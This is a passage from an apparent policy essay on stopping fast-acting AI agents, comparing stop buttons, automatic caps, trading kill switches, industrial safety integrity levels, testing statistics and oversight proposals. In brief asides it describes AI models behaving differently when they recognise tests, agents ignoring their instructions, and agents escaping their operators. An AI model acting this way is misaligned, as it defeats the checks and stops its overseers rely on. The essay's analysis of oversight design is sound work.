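It matters whether the time limit runs from the first wrong payment or from when the clerk presses the button. If it ran from the button press, a firm could pass with a button that works in one second, even though the clerk takes 80 seconds to decide to press it. If it runs from the first wrong payment, the limit for the agent in the worked example is 5 seconds, because each payment becomes final after 10. No clerk can meet that, so the firm would have to automate the halt or keep payments recallable for longer, and the standard lets the firm choose which.

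Under the €20,000 cap, the agent sends its twentieth payment of €1,000 at second 38, and the trip blocks the next one at second 40. By then 15 payments are final, and the program recalls the other five. The firm loses €15,000, compared with €40,000 when the clerk halts the agent at second 90. With a €5,000 cap, the trip would act at second 10, just in time to recall all five payments, and the firm would lose nothing.

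But a low cap also interrupts legitimate payments. If the firm normally pays thirty invoices of about €1,000 in a batch, a €5,000 cap would stop every batch, and the clerk would soon start approving the remaining payments without checking them. A narrower limit might work better. If the faulty agent keeps paying the same supplier, for example, the program could block any second payment of the same amount to that supplier on the same day.

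Caps work best for harms that a program can count. A recruitment agent could pause after twenty unreviewed rejections, but it is much harder to write a cap on how much confidential information a summary may reveal. Even a cap of one deletion doesn't help if that deletion destroys the database. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) similarly concludes that automatic checks on a running agent matter most when software can observe the events, the rules are precise and the intervention has to come before the harm. For other cases, it recommends relying on the system's design, human review and audits.

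### Limits and kill functions in trading

Financial regulators already require automatic limits on software that acts too fast for people to review. In November 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, which covers brokers with direct access to the markets. A broker's systems must reject orders that exceed its pre-set credit or capital limits or that appear to be mistakes. These checks happen before an order reaches the market, so they don't depend on anyone noticing a fault. Surveillance staff must also receive a report of each trade immediately. The rule doesn't expressly require a kill switch.

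The EU requires firms that trade by algorithm to have both automatic limits and a kill switch. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually known as RTS 6, these firms must have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue they use. Unexecuted orders are in-flight actions, because the exchange hasn't yet matched them with a buyer or seller. The kill function can't reverse a completed trade.

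Article 15 of RTS 6 requires automatic limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends. Once an algorithm has applied the same strategy a set number of times, the system must also disable it until a designated employee turns it back on. A similar limit on repetition would stop the faulty payments agent without anyone having to notice the fault, and a person would still decide whether to restart it.

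The European Commission explains in the preamble to RTS 6 that different risks need different controls, so the regulation also calls for alerts during trading and further checks afterwards. Article 16 requires the alerts within five seconds of the event that triggers them. This sets a legal time limit on part of "noticing" in the timing test, and the AI Act has no comparable limit.

Neither regime is a pure performance standard, because neither sets the amount a firm may lose. According to Mondaq, the SEC's staff leave the size of each limit to the broker's "reasonable business judgment". FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the industry body that supervises American brokers, describes firms with unreasonable limits and others that relied on a vendor's controls without understanding how they worked. Knight Capital had a limit too, but had not connected it to anything that could stop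 orders. To prevent such neglect, the SEC requires an annual review and a yearly certificate from the chief executive, according to another Mondaq article.

A broker that sets its limits too high puts its own capital at risk, but an employer whose AI recruitment agent wrongly rejects applicants bears little of the harm, so it would probably set a high limit. If lawmakers modelled rules for AI agents on the trading rules, they would therefore have to set some of the limits themselves, or at least say how firms must calculate them.

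### How process plants grade an automatic shutdown

Engineers at refineries and chemical plants also estimate how often an automatic trip will fail when the plant needs it. They use two international standards, IEC 61508 for safety-related electronic systems in general and IEC 61511 for the process industries. Both sort shutdown systems into four safety integrity levels by average probability of failure on demand. The last column shows how many tests a system would have to pass without a failure to demonstrate each level.

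| Level | Probability that the shutdown fails when needed | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | about 30 |
| 2 | from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 3 | from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 4 | from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |

These bands apply to a shutdown that the plant needs no more than once a year. If the plant needs it more often, IEC 61508 grades it by the number of dangerous failures per hour instead.

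A firm can work out the level it needs from the risk it is prepared to accept:

required probability of failure = acceptable accidents per year ÷ dangerous faults per year

Suppose a firm expects its payments agent to develop one dangerous fault a year and would accept one serious loss every 200 years. The trip may then fail on at most 1 in 200 faults, or 0.5%, which calls for level 2.

None of the people or AI monitors in the earlier experiments would reach even level 1. Even with the clearest summary, people approved about 24% of the bad requests, and the two monitors missed about 11% of what they should have caught. The comparison is slightly unfair, because recognising a bad request is harder than adding up payments. But it suggests a regulator who used these grades would give an overseer very little credit as a safeguard.

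Industrial plants usually combine several layers of protection. If an automatic shutdown fails once in 100 times and an operator fails once in four, both fail together once in 400 times if the failures are independent, which they may not be. In Anthropic's test, people refused only about 5% of the dangerous commands that the automatic check missed, compared with 13.6% overall, so those commands were apparently harder for people to recognise too.

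A trip can also break without anyone noticing, for example if a valve sticks. If hidden failures occur λ times a year and staff test the trip every T years, its average probability of failing on demand is roughly:

λ × T ÷ 2

If a trip develops one hidden failure every 40 years, testing it yearly leaves an average 0.025 × 1 ÷ 2 = 1.25% chance that it won't work when needed, which is level 1. Testing it monthly cuts that chance to about 0.1%, which is level 2. Regular drills are useful for software too. It doesn't stick like a valve, but an engineer may change a setting or disconnect a limit by mistake.

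The percentages mainly describe random hardware failures. For programming mistakes, IEC 61508 prescribes development and checking methods that become stricter at each higher level. An agent's trip would be mostly software, so its level would depend largely on how the firm built and checked it.

### How many tests are enough?

After n clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), as in the stand-down drills. For thirty or more trials, this is close to:

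3 ÷ n

To show that the trip fails less than once in 1,000 trials, a firm therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If the trip fails once, the upper bound on its failure rate rises to about 4.7 ÷ n, where n is the number of trials, and the firm needs about 4,700 trials in total.

Software can run 3,000 one-minute trials of an automatic trip in 50 hours. Testing a human overseer takes far longer because people become more alert when faults are common, so the test faults must be spread out. At one introduced fault per working day, 3,000 trials would take one overseer nearly 14 years. A firm could divide the trials among many people, but it would still have to pay for 3,000 days of work. The law can therefore require proof that an automatic trip is highly reliable, but it can't realistically require the same proof for a human overseer.

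The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the faults that will occur in use. If 1% of real faults are of a kind nobody thought to test, and the trip misses all of them, it will fail in at least 1% of real cases, however many trials it has passed. This is a serious weakness for AI agents, whose faults are harder to list in advance than a pump's.

A test result also applies only to the system as it was on the day of the test. RTS 6 requires firms to have test methods in place before they deploy or substantially update a trading algorithm, and a rule for AI agents would need something similar. Vendors may update a model every few weeks, and an employer may not know what changed. Keeping the trip separate from the model helps. A program that adds up payments on their way to the bank does the same sum whichever model sent them, so the firm has less reason to repeat every test when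 the model changes.

### Volkswagen and the trucks

Firms may also design a product to pass the test. Nearly half a million Volkswagen diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and switched on pollution controls that stayed off in ordinary driving, according to *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, a briefing for the US Congress (Yacobucci, 2015). *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash) reports that the cars emitted more than 40 times the permitted pollution on the road and that the company avoided discovery for nearly seven years. A more explicit ban wouldn't have helped, because the law already prohibited such "defeat devices", as The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* points out.

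Makers of heavy truck engines had done much the same in the 1990s. Coglianese and Nash report that the manufacturers programmed engines to meet the standard at particular speeds and loads. On long drives, the trucks emitted more than a million extra tons of nitrogen oxides. Coglianese and Nash conclude that a performance rule can be only as good as its test.

The provider of an AI agent could tune its trip to a published list of test faults in the same way. The agent might also behave differently in a test without anyone planning it, because AI models sometimes recognise artificial test environments. Researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring its cars on the road, and regulators could similarly introduce harmless faults into agents in real use. They could also keep the test faults secret and compare the test results with the firm's incident logs.

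A firm can also follow a performance standard honestly and still make things worse. *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (Coglianese, The Regulatory Review, 2017) describes how American regulators once required medicine containers that children couldn't open. Many adults struggled to open them too, so they left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning. A standard that rewards only a quick halt could have similar effects. The firm might cut the power and leave transactions half finished, or set the trip threshold so low that frustrated staff switch the trip off. So the standard would also have to require a safe halted state and limit false trips.

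### Rules that require a process

In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) doubt that fixed rules of any kind can be the main way to regulate AI. They argue that AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for a regulator to specify the right design or measure every harmful output. They prefer management-based rules, which they compare to a dog's leash because a firm has flexibility but must keep control of its system. The firm would document what the system is for, look for possible failures, test and monitor it, and keep revising its plan. Regulators or outside auditors could inspect the results.

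They accept performance tests for narrow tasks. An AI-assisted car brake, for example, should pass the same test as any other brake. A payments agent with a single link to a bank is fairly similar to the brake, so a strict numerical standard could suit it. A coding agent that can run any command is closer to the general-purpose systems they consider hard to test.

There is some evidence that management-based rules work. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found less toxic air pollution in American states that required prevention plans, and fewer foodborne illnesses after food producers had to plan for hazards. They also suggest that an outside review of Uber's plan for its self-driving cars might have led to more testing at night and perhaps prevented the fatal crash in Arizona.

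However, a plan helps against a fast agent only if it leads the firm to install a safeguard that acts quickly. The leash also depends on someone paying attention, and research on vigilance suggests that people who watch reliable systems often stop doing so. This is less of a problem for the managers and engineers Coglianese and Crum mainly have in mind, because they can take weeks to revise a plan.

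A firm may also write the plan and change nothing else. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on how companies manage AI, calls this "symbolic compliance". Such a plan protects people no better than a stop button that nobody can press in time. The review recommends that regulators focus less on exhaustive reports and more on who in the organisation is accountable for decisions.

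### Public approval before adoption

Green wants governments to establish whether oversight works before they use an algorithm. A government agency would first have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, and give evidence that people can oversee it as planned. It would then publish this justification, and couldn't use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the justification. The agency would also need good evidence that the oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions; otherwise, it couldn't use the algorithm. Green opposes both banning government algorithms completely and letting them make decisions alone.

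Under this proposal, a council that wanted a payments agent would have to test whether its clerks can stop the agent in time and publish the results. If the tests showed that they can't, the council could not present the clerks as a safeguard. This is one of the few measures that protect people from a system that does all its damage in a second, because it keeps the system from starting.

The proposal is harder to apply to private firms. It isn't clear who would approve a company's purchase of an accounts agent, and publishing its safeguards might help thieves. Frequent updates are also a problem, because the agent in use by June may differ from the one approved in March, and a public review for each update would be very slow. Green's approach therefore seems best suited to a few high-stakes government systems that rarely change.

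### Limits set before the agent runs

Baum and colleagues want a person to set an agent's rules before it starts and revise them after each run. They call this anticipatory oversight and call the rules a normative agenda.

Baum and colleagues build on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of how people supervise automated machines. The supervisor plans the task, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes if necessary and learns from the result. As machines take over more of the work, monitoring becomes harder, so Baum and colleagues would put more effort into the planning, teaching and learning. They also compare supervising an AI agent to delegating a task to an employee. A manager can rely on the employee's training and ask whether she understands why something matters, but a person delegating to an AI agent has no such assurance and must write much more down.

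For the payments agent, the agenda might contain a spending cap, a list of approved suppliers and an instruction to ask the clerk whenever an invoice doesn't match its order. The firm would be wise to enforce the cap and the list through separate software, because the agent may misread or ignore an instruction. Baum and colleagues' list of possible failures includes a badly specified agenda, an agent that doesn't comply with it, and an inspection that misses the problem.

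They also discuss the objection that the agenda may give people only an illusion of control. Yan's experiment with standing rules gives this worry some support, though nobody in it had the chance to improve the rules after seeing the results.

It is also hard to decide who should answer for the outcome. Baum and colleagues argue that the person who set the agenda is morally answerable for what the agent does, even if she wasn't at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. This seems fair for a research leader who chose to let an agent handle her letters. It is much less fair for a clerk whose employer chose the agent and gave her an hour to write the rules. She could become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for something she had little control over.

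### Several stops, emergency orders and fallbacks

Perez would require every firm that controls a place where an agent can be halted to keep a working stop there and use it when ordered. Before deployment, these firms would agree on a plan that binds them all.

A public agency could also order computing providers, hosts of AI models and the services that carry an agent's requests to interrupt a particular activity, if necessary to prevent serious and imminent harm. The agency would give reasons for each order and say what must happen before a restart, and the order would expire after a short time unless the agency renewed it. Under H.R. 9917, the American kill switch bill, orders would go only to the company that operates the AI, and only after an incident. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to comply in the meantime. The bill sets no time limit on an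 order and no conditions for lifting it.

Perez also discusses proposals for chips that stop working unless a regulator or the manufacturer regularly renews their authorisation. This would reverse the usual default, because the agent would halt if nobody did anything. But somebody would still have to decide whether to renew, and on what evidence.

In the rest of the plan, Perez assumes that some stops will fail. Equipment that an agent controls, such as a cooker, would have a clearly marked manual control that anyone present could use without a password. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to keep a minimum service going without AI, and institutions would keep copies of essential records where agents can't reach them. Perez would also require a delay before some actions, such as a transfer or a deletion, become irreversible, so that a person could review and cancel them.

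Perez acknowledges that each extra stop gives an impostor another opportunity to halt the system. Emergency orders are also slow compared with an agent. Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to withdraw its models in June 2026, and the payments agent could have sent 2,700 payments in that time. Emergency orders are better suited to an agent that has escaped its operator and keeps running for days.

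### How the measures compare

We assume in the table that each measure works as its supporters intend. Most of the measures still need a human stop, because rules, caps and tests cover only the faults that someone foresaw.

| Requirement | If harm takes seconds | If harm takes hours | If harm takes days | Still needs a human stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop button alone | too late for the first harm, but can limit later harm | works if someone is watching | works if someone recognises the fault | it is the human stop |
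| Tested maximum time to stop | pushes the firm to automate the halt | reveals whether overseers are fast enough | easy to meet once someone notices the fault | depends on how the firm meets the standard |
| Automatic limits with a kill function | cap any harm that software can count | cap it in the same way | may miss slow harm that stays under the limit | yes |
| Graded automatic shutdown | works at a known reliability for defined faults | same | same, if a sensor can detect the fault | yes |
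| Management process | helps only if the plan led to automatic protection | can provide alarms and enough staff | can find and correct a pattern | yes |
| Public approval before adoption | can keep the system out of use | can demand proof that overseers cope | same | yes, if the approval relies on an overseer |
| Limits set before the agent runs | block foreseen actions if separate software enforces them | the agent can hand doubtful cases to a person | inspection can improve the rules | yes |
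| Several stops and emergency orders | too slow unless the stops are automatic | can work if the firms have a plan | can halt an agent that has escaped its operator | yes, though someone outside the firm may order it |
| Manual controls, fallback services and separate records | make some harm recoverable | keep essential services running | same | yes |
| Delay or review before actions take effect | gives a person time to cancel | may add useful time | adds little | yes after a delay; less so if a person approves every action |
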